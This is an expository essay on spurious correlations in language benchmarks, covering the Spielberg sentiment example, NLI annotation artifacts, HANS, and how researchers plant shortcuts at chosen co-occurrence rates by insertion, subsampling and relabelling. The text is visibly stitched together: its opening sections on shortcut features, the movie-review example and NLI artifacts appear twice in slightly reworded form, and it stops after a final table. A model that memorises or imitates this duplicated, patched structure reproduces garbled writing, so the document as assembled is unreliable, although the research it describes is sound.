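# Spurious correlations in language benchmarks as a test of whether models can be steered away from shortcut features

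## What a shortcut feature is and why it serves as a stress test

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of an input and its label that holds in the training data but isn't the reason the label is correct. Text datasets contain many of these links. Researchers use them to test whether they can control which properties of the input a language model uses. They find or plant one in a dataset, check whether a model relies on it, and then try to make the model stop.

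Wang and Culotta (2020) give a simple example in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They fitted a classifier to 10,662 movie-review sentences, half positive and half negative. The classifier used only word counts, and training gave each word a weight that pushed the prediction towards one label or the other. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive weights, but so did "spielberg". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name appears mostly in positive sentences, but the name doesn't make a review positive. The name of Steven Seagal, an actor best known for martial-arts films, got a larger negative weight than the word "failure".

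(The example often travels with the wrong dataset attached. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, place it in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, whereas Wang and Culotta used a collection that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005. SST-2 does have shortcut words of its own: *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) lists "sitcom" and "recycled" among them, after a check by human annotators.)

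To decide that "spielberg" is spurious and "masterpiece" isn't, Wang and Culotta asked whether one would expect the word to help determine the label, all else being equal. They approximated this by searching for pairs of sentences with similar contexts but a different word in the same position. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive, so the name made no difference. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", but these two sentences had opposite labels.

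The core feature is the property that determines the correct label, here the sentiment of the sentence. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, and may not correlate with it in other data. It becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it to predict. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, draws this distinction and adds that the task determines which features are relevant. In an image dataset of land birds and water birds, the background is a spurious feature if the task is to recognise the bird, and the core feature if the task is to recognise the habitat.

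A shortcut feature does no visible harm while it still correlates with the label. It can cause errors under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ statistically from its training data. If Spielberg makes a bad film, many negative reviews will mention his name, and the classifier may label them positive. Wang and Culotta also worry that toxicity filters may learn to treat the names of ethnic groups as signs of abuse, because those groups are often the targets of abuse.

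Modern language models are far more capable than a table of word weights, but the way people adapt them to a task still lets them learn shortcuts. Developers usually pretrain a model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller set of labelled examples for the task, as Du, He and colleagues (2022) describe in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error over all the examples. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and write the quantity as E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the expected loss ℓ when the model f reads text x and the correct label is y. The formula does not measure how the model gets from the text to the label. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ordinary training will favour a spurious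 feature if it goes closely with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature.

### How researchers found shortcuts in benchmarks

Much of the early evidence came from natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis (meaning the hypothesis must be true), contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails the hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral.

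Natural language inference should be impossible without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), the other large dataset for the task, it got 53.9% right, compared with 35.4% for guessing.

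The clues came from how people built the data. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they found quick ways to do it. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add a negation, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The example in the SNLI instructions used "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed sentence, which probably gave them the idea. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. No single example is wrong, and the problem is entirely in how often these patterns occur with each label.

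They then split the test sets into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three proper inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. A gap of 20 points is hard to explain without shortcuts, but I would not attribute all of it to them, since an easy item may also contain a simple and legitimate inference, such as from "dog" to "animal".

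## What a shortcut feature is and why it serves as a stress test

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of an input and its correct label that holds in the training data but is not the reason the label is correct. Text datasets contain many of them. Researchers use them to test whether they can control which features a language model uses. They find a spurious correlation in a dataset or add one, check whether a model relies on it, and then try to make the model stop.

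Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give a simple example. They trained a classifier on 10,662 movie-review sentences, half positive and half negative. The classifier used only word counts, and it learned a weight for each word that pushed the prediction towards one label or the other. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive weights, and so did "spielberg". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name appears mostly in positive sentences, but the name doesn't make a review positive. Similarly, the name of the actor Steven Seagal got a larger negative weight than the word "failure".

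Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That!*, place the Spielberg example in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, but Wang and Culotta used a collection that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005. SST-2 does have its own shortcut words, and *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) lists "sitcom" and "recycled" among them, after a check by human annotators.

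Wang and Culotta count "spielberg" as spurious and "masterpiece" as genuine because, all else being equal, one would expect only "masterpiece" to help determine the label. To approximate this test, they searched for pairs of sentences with similar contexts but a different word in place of the one being tested. They matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive, so the name made no difference. When they matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with "it's rare to see a movie that", the label flipped.

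The core feature is the property that determines the correct label, in this case the sentiment of the sentence. A spurious feature goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it and may not go with it elsewhere. It becomes a shortcut only once a model uses it to predict. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) draws this distinction and also points out that the task determines which features are relevant. In a well-known image dataset of land birds and water birds, the background is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, but core if the task is to recognise the habitat.

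A shortcut does little visible harm while the link holds. It can cause errors under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ statistically from its training data. If Spielberg makes a bad film, many negative reviews will mention his name, and the classifier may label them positive.

Modern language models are far more capable than a table of word weights, but the usual way of adapting them to a task still lets them rely on shortcuts. Du, He and colleagues (2022) describe this process in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller set of labelled examples for the task. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error over all the examples. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and write the average error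 as E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the expected loss ℓ when the model f reads text x and the correct label is y. This quantity doesn't measure how the model gets from the text to the label. As a result, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, ordinary training will favour a spurious feature if it is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn than the core feature.

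### How researchers found shortcuts in benchmarks

Much of the early evidence came from natural language inference. The task is to read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (the hypothesis must be true), contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). Given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock is entailed, while the hypothesis that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral.

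Nobody should be able to do natural language inference reliably without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of examples correctly on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI (MNLI), the two large datasets for the task. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%, respectively.

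The clues came from how people built the data. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and they found quick ways to do it. Adding a negation is an easy way to contradict a sentence, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". They probably got the idea from the SNLI instructions, which used "animals" and "outdoors" in the example of an entailed sentence. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. They stress that artifacts skew the mix of examples without making any particular example incorrect.

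They then split the test sets into "easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Shortcuts may not explain all of this large gap, since an easy item may also contain a simple, legitimate inference, such as from "dog" to "animal". The negation cue has since become a standard robustness test. In the version that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples combine a negation word with the label "entailment".

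In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested their suspicion that models use a shortcut based on sentence structure, predicting that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. That rule often works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". They also tested two narrower versions of the rule. In the first, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". In the second, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

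Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84.1% on the ordinary MNLI test after fine-tuning on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three older models labeled nearly every pair "entailment". They were almost always right when that was the correct answer, but when it wasn't, they mostly scored below 10%, where random guessing would score 50%.

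Crowd workers found the sentences harder than MNLI, which could suggest that the sentences are just odd. They scored 76% overall, while linguists reached 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so the overlap rule doesn't explain their errors.

HANS is still in use, and it still exposes models that rely on shortcuts. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of its items. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses accuracy on the non-entailment half as its key measure of reliance on shallow heuristics.

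Results for current large models are more mixed. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight of them on new items that could not have been in their training data, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the cue-free ones. With only nouns and verbs left, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of that accuracy on the cue-free items than on the MNLI-style ones. Yet on intact cue-free items the models scored 93–98%. So they can draw the inference without the cues, and they can also fall back on the cues when the meaning is gone. It is unclear which they do on ordinary MNLI items. The set is also small, and for most items only one volunteer checked the label.

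### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data, a random part of the dataset that they set aside before training. Because the split is random, the training data and the held-out data contain the same spurious correlations. Two rules that give the same answer on every held-out example get the same score, even if they would give different answers on other data.

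Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Accuracy on held-out images from the same source can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

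In real datasets, a shortcut and the intended rule rarely give the same answer on every example, but a shortcut can stay hidden if they differ on only a few. The MNLI training set has 392,702 examples, and McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 that contradict the word-overlap rule, against 2,158 that support it. On held-out data with the same mix, a model could get every contradicting example wrong and still score 99.93%. About half of the 261 also have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could get them right by learning a second shortcut instead of giving up the first.

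The better model can even have lower held-out accuracy. When Wang and Culotta removed spurious words from their movie-review classifier, performance improved by up to 20% on sentences where those words had pointed to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence containing "spielberg". It fell by about 20% on sentences where the words had helped. The second kind is more common, so the overall score fell, and anyone choosing between the two classifiers by that score would have kept the shortcut.

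In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations in which models learn shortcuts. In the first, the spurious feature carries extra information in the training data, so the most accurate model has to use it. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. In the second, which they call underspecification, many different models reach the same held-out accuracy, and the data don't determine which one training produces. Changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as a model's starting weights, could produce models with different shortcuts. The difference matters for removing shortcuts, because in the underspecified case a model can drop one without losing any held-out accuracy.

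Telling such models apart requires a stress test, which D'Amour and colleagues define as an evaluation that probes a model by observing its outputs on specially designed inputs. A tester can split a test set by some feature and compare accuracy across the parts, as with the easy and hard SNLI items. HANS instead draws its items from a different distribution. A tester can also edit a single text, for example by swapping "spielberg" for "kevin", and see whether the prediction changes. A stress test also exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions. It failed when it couldn't see the questioner's face.

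### Why researchers plant shortcuts on purpose

Stress tests on natural shortcuts can only cover shortcuts that someone has already identified. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) could draw on only seven known types for question answering and three for natural language inference. Of the seven, five were significant for most of the models it tested.

Knowing that a cue predicts a benchmark's answers may not show whether models use it. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on single words, word pairs and measures such as readability. These classifiers could predict the correct answers on several of 19 benchmarks for large language models, and some language models did better on the items that the classifiers got right. The researchers call their evidence on whether the models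 use these patterns inconclusive, which seems fair because those items might be easier for other reasons.

Planting the shortcut avoids both problems. Suppose an experimenter arranges a set of film reviews so that a harmless keyword appears mostly in positive ones. She knows the correct answer for every review and the answer a model would give if it relied only on the keyword. If a model labels a negative review positive when the keyword is present, but negative when she removes it, the keyword very likely caused the error.

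An experimenter can control how strongly a keyword predicts a label, usually by setting the co-occurrence rate, ρ. This is the share of texts containing the keyword that have the label tied to it. With two equally common labels, a rate of 50% means the keyword doesn't help predict the label, and 100% means it predicts the label perfectly. Lamb and colleagues vary this rate across several test sets to see whether a model's behaviour holds up when the link weakens or changes.

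Scoring is also easy because the output is a label. A program can mark thousands of answers without a human judge, so the experimenter can run the same test on many models and many kinds of steering. Steering here means any intervention meant to change which feature a model uses, whether in the training data, the training objective, the prompt or the model's internals. The drawback is that the test is artificial, since few real cases of bias look like a pasted-in keyword.

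A test of this kind can measure three different things, which are easy to confuse. The simplest is whether the model uses the spurious feature at all. Texts are informative about this when the core and spurious features point to different labels.

A stress test can also check whether an intervention stops a model from relying on a shortcut. The test needs to show that the model has switched to the core feature and not to another shortcut. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-like examples, and most then did very well on HANS. But when they withheld some sentence types from the added data, the results were mixed. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences where "entailment" was correct, probably because the only passives in the added examples had the opposite label.

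The last question is whether the model can switch between features on request. Lamb and colleagues give a model the same text under different instructions. The model should give the true label when told to focus on the core feature or to ignore the spurious one. When told to focus on the spurious feature, it should give the label tied to that feature, even if that label is wrong for the original task. A model that has lost all access to the keyword would pass a test of whether it can stop using the shortcut, but would fail this one. A model might also follow every such instruction and still take the shortcut when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Lamb and colleagues also test with no focus instruction.

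## Building a dataset with a chosen co-occurrence rate

Lamb and colleagues write the co-occurrence rate, which they also call predictivity, as a conditional probability:

ρ(s) = P(Y = y_s | S = s)

S is the spurious feature and s is one of its values. Y is the correct label, and y_s is the label the experimenter wants to pair with s. In one dataset, S is a keyword, either "Bayesian" or "Pineapple". The label y_s is positive for "Bayesian" and negative for "Pineapple", so ρ(Bayesian) is the share of reviews containing "Bayesian" that are positive.

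People who build such datasets often can't set ρ directly, because they start with labelled texts and decide how often to add the keyword to the texts of each label. That fixes a different rate, q = P(S = s | Y = y_s), which here is the share of positive reviews that contain "Bayesian". The difference matters because ρ, not q, describes how well a model could do by looking only at the keyword.

Bayes' rule connects the two. The share of all reviews that are positive and also contain "Bayesian" comes out the same whether one starts from the keyword or from the label:

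ρ(s) × P(S = s) = q × P(Y = y_s)

ρ and q are equal when the keyword is as common as the label it goes with, for example when "Bayesian" appears in half of the reviews and half of the reviews are positive. Otherwise, the dataset's co-occurrence rate differs from the one the builder specified.

### Inserting a cue into existing texts

Lamb and colleagues made their Spurious Sentiment dataset from SST-5, a collection of film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale, which they reduced to negative and positive. Each sentence was matched to a keyword by its label, "Bayesian" for positive and "Pineapple" for negative. With probability q they used the matching keyword, and otherwise they used the other one. A language model (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) then rewrote the sentence to include the chosen keyword, and the sentence kept its original label.

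Suppose they do this to 2,000 reviews, half of them positive, with q = 0.9. On average, 900 positive reviews get "Bayesian" and 100 get "Pineapple", while 900 negative reviews get "Pineapple" and 100 get "Bayesian". Of the 1,000 "Bayesian" reviews, 900 are positive, so ρ is 0.9 as well. (The coin tosses add a little noise. The count of 900 will typically be off by about ten.)

Now suppose that 70% of the reviews are positive and nothing else changes. Write π for the share of positive reviews. A review can contain "Bayesian" because it is positive and kept its proposed keyword, which happens with probability πq, or because it is negative and the coin switched its keyword, which happens with probability (1 − π)(1 − q). Only the reviews of the first kind are positive, so

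ρ(Bayesian) = πq / [πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)]

and, by the same reasoning for negative reviews,

ρ(Pineapple) = (1 − π)q / [(1 − π)q + π(1 − q)].

With π = 0.7 and q = 0.9, ρ(Bayesian) is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955, and ρ(Pineapple) is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.794. The table gives the expected counts.

| | 1,000 positive, 1,000 negative | 1,400 positive, 600 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive with "Bayesian" | 900 | 1,260 |
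| Positive with "Pineapple" | 100 | 140 |
| Negative with "Pineapple" | 900 | 540 |
| Negative with "Bayesian" | 100 | 60 |
| ρ(Bayesian) | 0.900 | 0.955 |
| ρ(Pineapple) | 0.900 | 0.794 |

The builder used the same setting for both keywords, but one became a stronger cue than the other. If a model then relied more on "Bayesian", readers might attribute this to the word itself, when the mix of labels could be the cause. Lamb and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the labels balanced in every part of the dataset, so that π = 1/2 and both formulas reduce to q.

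In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset that shows how far the two rates can differ when there are more than two labels. They took Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars and deleted every existing "honestly". Then they inserted the word at the start of a random sentence in 0% of one-star reviews, 25% of two-star, 50% of three-star, 75% of four-star and 100% of five-star reviews. They controlled the shortcut's strength by multiplying these percentages by λ, which they set to 1, 0.8 or 0.6 for training.

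Each of these rates measures how often the shortcut appears among examples with a given label. If the five ratings are equally common and λ is 1, every five-star review contains "honestly", but only 40% of the reviews containing "honestly" have five stars.

That 40% stays the same as λ decreases. At λ = 0.6, "honestly" appears in 60% of five-star reviews and 30% of reviews overall, and five-star reviews still make up 40% of those that contain it. The shortcut does get weaker, because the word becomes rarer and its absence becomes less informative. One-star reviews make up 40% of the reviews without "honestly" at λ = 1, but about 29% at λ = 0.6. So λ is a reasonable way to vary the strength of a shortcut within this benchmark, but a result at λ = 0.6 is not comparable with a result at ρ = 0.6 from another dataset.

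Zhou and colleagues also insert cues that are less obvious than a single word. In one version, they add a phrase chosen at random from 15 with similar meanings, such as "frankly speaking". In another, they add a sentence saying the review was written in a particular country or city, and they name countries more often at higher ratings. The test set uses places that don't appear in the training set, so a model can only use this shortcut if it has learned the category and not just a list of names. In a third version, they use a language model to rewrite whole reviews in a formal or casual register, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

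Their beer reviews need no rewriting. The task is to predict the rating for "palate", which is how the beer feels in the mouth. They attach a real review of the aroma or the appearance to each palate review, and choose aroma more often when the palate rating is high. In a variant, they always attach an aroma review, usually one with the same rating as the palate review. The shortcut is then an opinion about another property of a beer, which seems much closer to the correlations in real reviews.

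Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, also avoid rewriting the reviews, but more crudely, by adding strings such as "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy". This imitates training data in which most reviews from one website happen to be positive. The link holds in 90% of the training reviews, and they lower that share in steps to 10% in the test data. In a separate experiment, they tie the labels to stop words, which are very common words such as "and" and "the". They use equal numbers of positive and negative reviews throughout, so here too the two rates should coincide.

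None of these rates measures how noticeable a cue is. One keyword in a long review can have the same ρ as that keyword before every other noun, but the two test different things. Yu and colleagues also ran versions with four and eight times as much injected noise. ρ also doesn't depend on how many texts contain the cue. In ActorCorr, a set of IMDb film reviews, the experimenters take reviews that already mention an actor and change the name to Morgan Freeman in positive reviews or Adam Sandler in negative ones. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which only 5% of reviews get a new name. In half of its training data, the name always agrees with the label. A shortcut can therefore be perfectly reliable where it occurs but no help with the other 95% of reviews.

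Insertion gives the experimenter the most control, but it can damage the texts, most obviously by making them unlike anything a person would write. Film reviews rarely mention pineapples, for example, and a model might treat such an out-of-place word differently from an ordinary one. To limit this, Lamb and colleagues instruct the model that inserts the word to make as few changes as possible, blend the word in, and avoid simply adding a clause at the end. Swapping one actor for another gives more natural sentences, but Grunenwald and colleagues point out that a pretrained model may already associate these names with good or bad films. The cue would then have some effect before the experimenter ties it to a label.

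Inserted text can also change the sentiment. Lamb and colleagues tell the rewriting model not to do this, but each review keeps its old label whether or not the model complies. If a dull film becomes "as sweet as a pineapple", the review's label is questionable. The risk is greater when a model rewrites the whole text. In an illustration by Zhou and colleagues, the formal version of "Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel." ends with the words "truly delightful". That is still clearly positive, but if the labels are star ratings, a little added enthusiasm could make a four-star review read like a five-star one. If formal rewrites tend to be more enthusiastic, enthusiasm could also become a second shortcut, and a model that seems to rely on formality may be relying on enthusiasm instead.

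### Choosing which texts to keep

Subsampling avoids these problems because it doesn't alter any text or label. The builder finds a feature that already varies across a dataset and keeps more texts from some combinations of feature and label than from others.

Lamb and colleagues built such a dataset from MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from several genres. In their version, SMNLI, government texts are tied to contradiction, fiction to neutral, and travel writing to entailment. For each example, they picked one of these genres at random. With probability ρ they chose the label tied to that genre, and otherwise they chose one of the other two labels at random. They then drew a sentence pair with that genre and label from MNLI.

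This procedure chooses the genre first and then the label, so it sets ρ directly, without conversion by Bayes' rule. At ρ = 0.9, the expected counts among 300 government pairs are 270 contradictions, 15 neutral pairs and 15 entailments. Lamb and colleagues built a second set the same way from three other genres (face-to-face conversations, texts about the September 11 attacks, and the magazine *Verbatim*) so that they can also test models on genres absent from training.

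Feder, Wald and colleagues applied the method to CEBaB, a dataset of short OpenTable restaurant reviews, in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023). CEBaB records whether each review conveys a positive or negative view of the food, service, noise and ambiance. They marked a review as mentioning food if it conveyed either view of it, then dropped reviews until mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the restaurant's rating. They wanted to imitate differences between reviewers, some of whom describe everything while others write very little.

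If Feder and colleagues' correlation of 0.72 is the usual correlation coefficient, and if the feature and the rating each split the reviews in half, it corresponds to a co-occurrence rate ρ of 0.86. Under these assumptions, the coefficient equals 2ρ − 1, so a coefficient of zero corresponds to ρ = 0.5. A value of 0.72 therefore means a much stronger shortcut as a correlation than as a co-occurrence rate. Readers who compare results across papers need to check which scale each paper uses.

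Subsampling discards data. Suppose a dataset has two labels and a feature with two values, and each of the four combinations has 1,000 texts. To reach ρ = 0.9, the builder can keep all 2,000 texts in which the feature agrees with its label, but only about 222 of the 2,000 in which it doesn't. That leaves 2,222 texts out of 4,000. With three genres, three labels and 1,000 texts in each of the nine combinations, about 3,333 out of 9,000 remain. The loss is worse if the original dataset is uneven, because the smallest combination limits how many texts the builder can keep from the others. It is also a more serious problem for CEBaB, where Feder and colleagues started from a split with only 1,755 reviews, than for MNLI, which has hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs.

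It is also harder to tell what the planted feature is. "Pineapple" is one word, and an experimenter can take it out again. Genre is a mixture of vocabulary, topics, sentence length and tone, and a model could pick up any of these. Reviews that mention food are probably longer than reviews that don't, so a model trained on the filtered CEBaB data might learn to use length. This may not matter much when testing whether a model fails when the correlation changes, but it matters a lot if an experimenter wants to find and remove one specific feature inside the model.

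### When the feature carries no information

Lamb and colleagues set the co-occurrence rate ρ in their training data to 1/N, where N is the number of labels, which gives 1/2 for Spurious Sentiment and 1/3 for SMNLI. They do this to get a balanced set, in which the spurious feature and the correct label are statistically independent. If the correct label and the label tied to the spurious feature were correlated, a model could partly guess one from the other and would have less reason to follow an instruction to switch between them.

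Independence means that knowing the feature doesn't change the probability of any label, so P(Y = y | S = s) = P(Y = y) for every s and y. In Spurious Sentiment, when q = 1/2, a fair coin flip determines which keyword a review gets, regardless of its sentiment, so half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain "Bayesian". If the labels are balanced, half of the "Bayesian" reviews are positive, so ρ is 1/2.

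If 70% of the reviews were positive, the fair coin would still make the keyword independent of the label. But ρ(Bayesian) would be 0.7 and ρ(Pineapple) 0.3, because about 70% of any random selection of reviews would be positive. In general, a feature is uninformative when its co-occurrence rate equals the overall frequency of the label it is paired with. That frequency is 1/N only when the labels are balanced, so the rule needs both conditions.

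With three labels, even these two conditions aren't enough. Suppose a third of government texts are contradictions and the rest are entailments, a third of fiction texts are neutral and the rest are contradictions, and a third of travel texts are entailments and the rest are neutral. Then ρ is 1/3 for every genre, and each label makes up a third of the dataset. Yet a model that uses only the genre can get two thirds of the answers right by always choosing the genre's most common label.

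SMNLI doesn't have this problem because Lamb and colleagues split the remaining 2/3 of cases evenly between the two untied labels. All three labels are therefore equally likely in every genre, at 1/3 each. Anyone building a balanced dataset with more than two labels should check the whole table of features and labels, not just ρ.

Such a dataset is balanced only for the feature its builder chose. For example, sampling by genre doesn't remove MNLI's negation cue, so a model trained on SMNLI can still use words such as "never" as a shortcut.

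### Changing the labels

A builder can also leave the texts alone and change some of the labels. For example, an experimenter might want the word "wonderful" to predict a positive label in IMDb film reviews at a rate of 0.9. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain the word and 800 of them are positive. The other 200 might praise a wonderful cast but criticize the script. Relabeling 100 of these as positive would raise the rate from 0.8 to 0.9.

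The experimenter can insert "wonderful" into 1,000 more positive reviews, which brings the rate to 1,800 out of 2,000. Alternatively, she can discard 111 of the 200 negative reviews or relabel 100 of them as positive. Relabelling changes the fewest items and loses no data, but it makes 100 labels wrong.

A sentiment adjective such as "wonderful" is an awkward choice for insertion because it is often part of why a review is positive, so adding it could easily change the sentiment. Relabelling leaves the text and its sentiment unchanged, but it also blurs the line between core and spurious features, because it makes the training labels depend partly on the adjective. A model that uses the adjective is then learning something true about those labels. To count this as a mistake, the experimenter has to keep the original labels and grade the model on them.

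In part of their study, Grunenwald and colleagues assign each training text a class, which is random for half of the texts and the true class for the other half. When the assigned class differs from the true label, they often overwrite the label with it. In a task with two classes, the assigned class is wrong for a quarter of the texts. On Amazon book reviews they overwrite the label in 80% of these cases, so about 20% of the training labels end up wrong. The same arithmetic gives 12.5% for their film-plot dataset, where they overwrite half of the differing labels, and 30% for a news dataset with four classes. They evaluate the models on clean labels.

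Wrong labels also lower the accuracy that a model can reach from the meaning of the text. If 20% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, a model that classifies every review correctly will agree with only 80% of them. A spurious feature that agrees with 90% is then the better predictor, and ordinary training will favour it. Experimenters sometimes want this effect. In another part of the study, Grunenwald and colleagues apply label noise at a rate of 20% so that the meaning of the text doesn't dominate the planted cue. However, the noise gives the shortcut an advantage that it might not have in clean data.

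### Three causes of a spurious correlation

The same co-occurrence rate can have different causes, and the cause affects how the rate is likely to change when someone uses the model elsewhere. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore sort planted shortcuts by cause. They use three tasks: judging whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, assigning news articles to one of four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task and cause, they build two training sets, called environments. The shortcut correlates with the label in the same direction in both, but more strongly in one. The strengths must differ because the training method they study discards features whose link to the label varies between environments. A third dataset, used for testing, reverses the correlation.

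In the simplest case, the label itself produces the spurious feature. Feder and colleagues describe a natural example that roughly fits. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, and each caregiver has their own style of writing notes, so the style of a note predicts the diagnosis. This link can disappear when a hospital changes how it assigns patients.

Grunenwald and colleagues imitate this with meaningless tokens, such as "moon" and "sun" for the two classes of book reviews. They insert the token before every occurrence of common function words such as "the" and "of", which spreads the cue across the whole text. The parameter p_c, which is the same as q, is the probability that the token agrees with the label, given the label. It equals ρ in a two-class task because the classes are balanced.

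In confounding, a hidden third factor influences both the label and the feature, and neither causes the other. For instance, a film festival might attract better films and also require its critics to write in a house style. Reviews in that style would be mostly positive, although neither the style nor the quality of the film causes the other. Here the hidden factor is the randomly drawn or copied class from the relabelling procedure. Grunenwald and colleagues overwrite some labels with this class and insert into the text a token that usually matches it, so the class influences both. The parameter a is the probability that the token does not match the class, so a small a means a strong shortcut.

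The parameter a isn't a co-occurrence rate, so comparing it with the other settings takes some arithmetic. In the book-review task, the training label equals the hidden factor in about 95% of cases, so the token agrees with the training label about 94% of the time when a = 0.01 and about 86% when a = 0.10. The true label agrees with the training label 80% of the time, so at both values of a the shortcut predicts the training label better than the core feature does. In the film-plot task, the token agrees with the training label about 87% and 80% of the time at the same values of a, but the true label agrees with it 87.5% of the time, so the shortcut isn't the better predictor there.

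Selecting which examples enter a dataset can create a correlation between a feature and the label even when neither affects the other. If a website publishes every positive review but only the long negative ones, the short published reviews are all positive, even if length and sentiment were unrelated among the submitted reviews. Statisticians call the publication decision a collider because length and sentiment both affect it. Looking only at published reviews creates a correlation between the two.

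Grunenwald and colleagues do this by subsampling, using features that the texts already have. For book reviews, the feature is the star rating, and the typical cases are helpful reviews with four or five stars and unhelpful reviews with one or two. For film plots, the typical cases are romances with long descriptions and thrillers with short ones. They leave out descriptions of medium length, which by their definition are about half of the total. For news, they pair each topic with a quarter of the range of article lengths, from the shortest articles for world news to the longest for science and technology. The parameter p_s is the share of typical cases among the texts they keep.

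| Cause | Parameter | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the feature | p_c: token agrees with the label | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Confounding | a: token departs from the hidden factor | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Selection | p_s: share of typical cases kept | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

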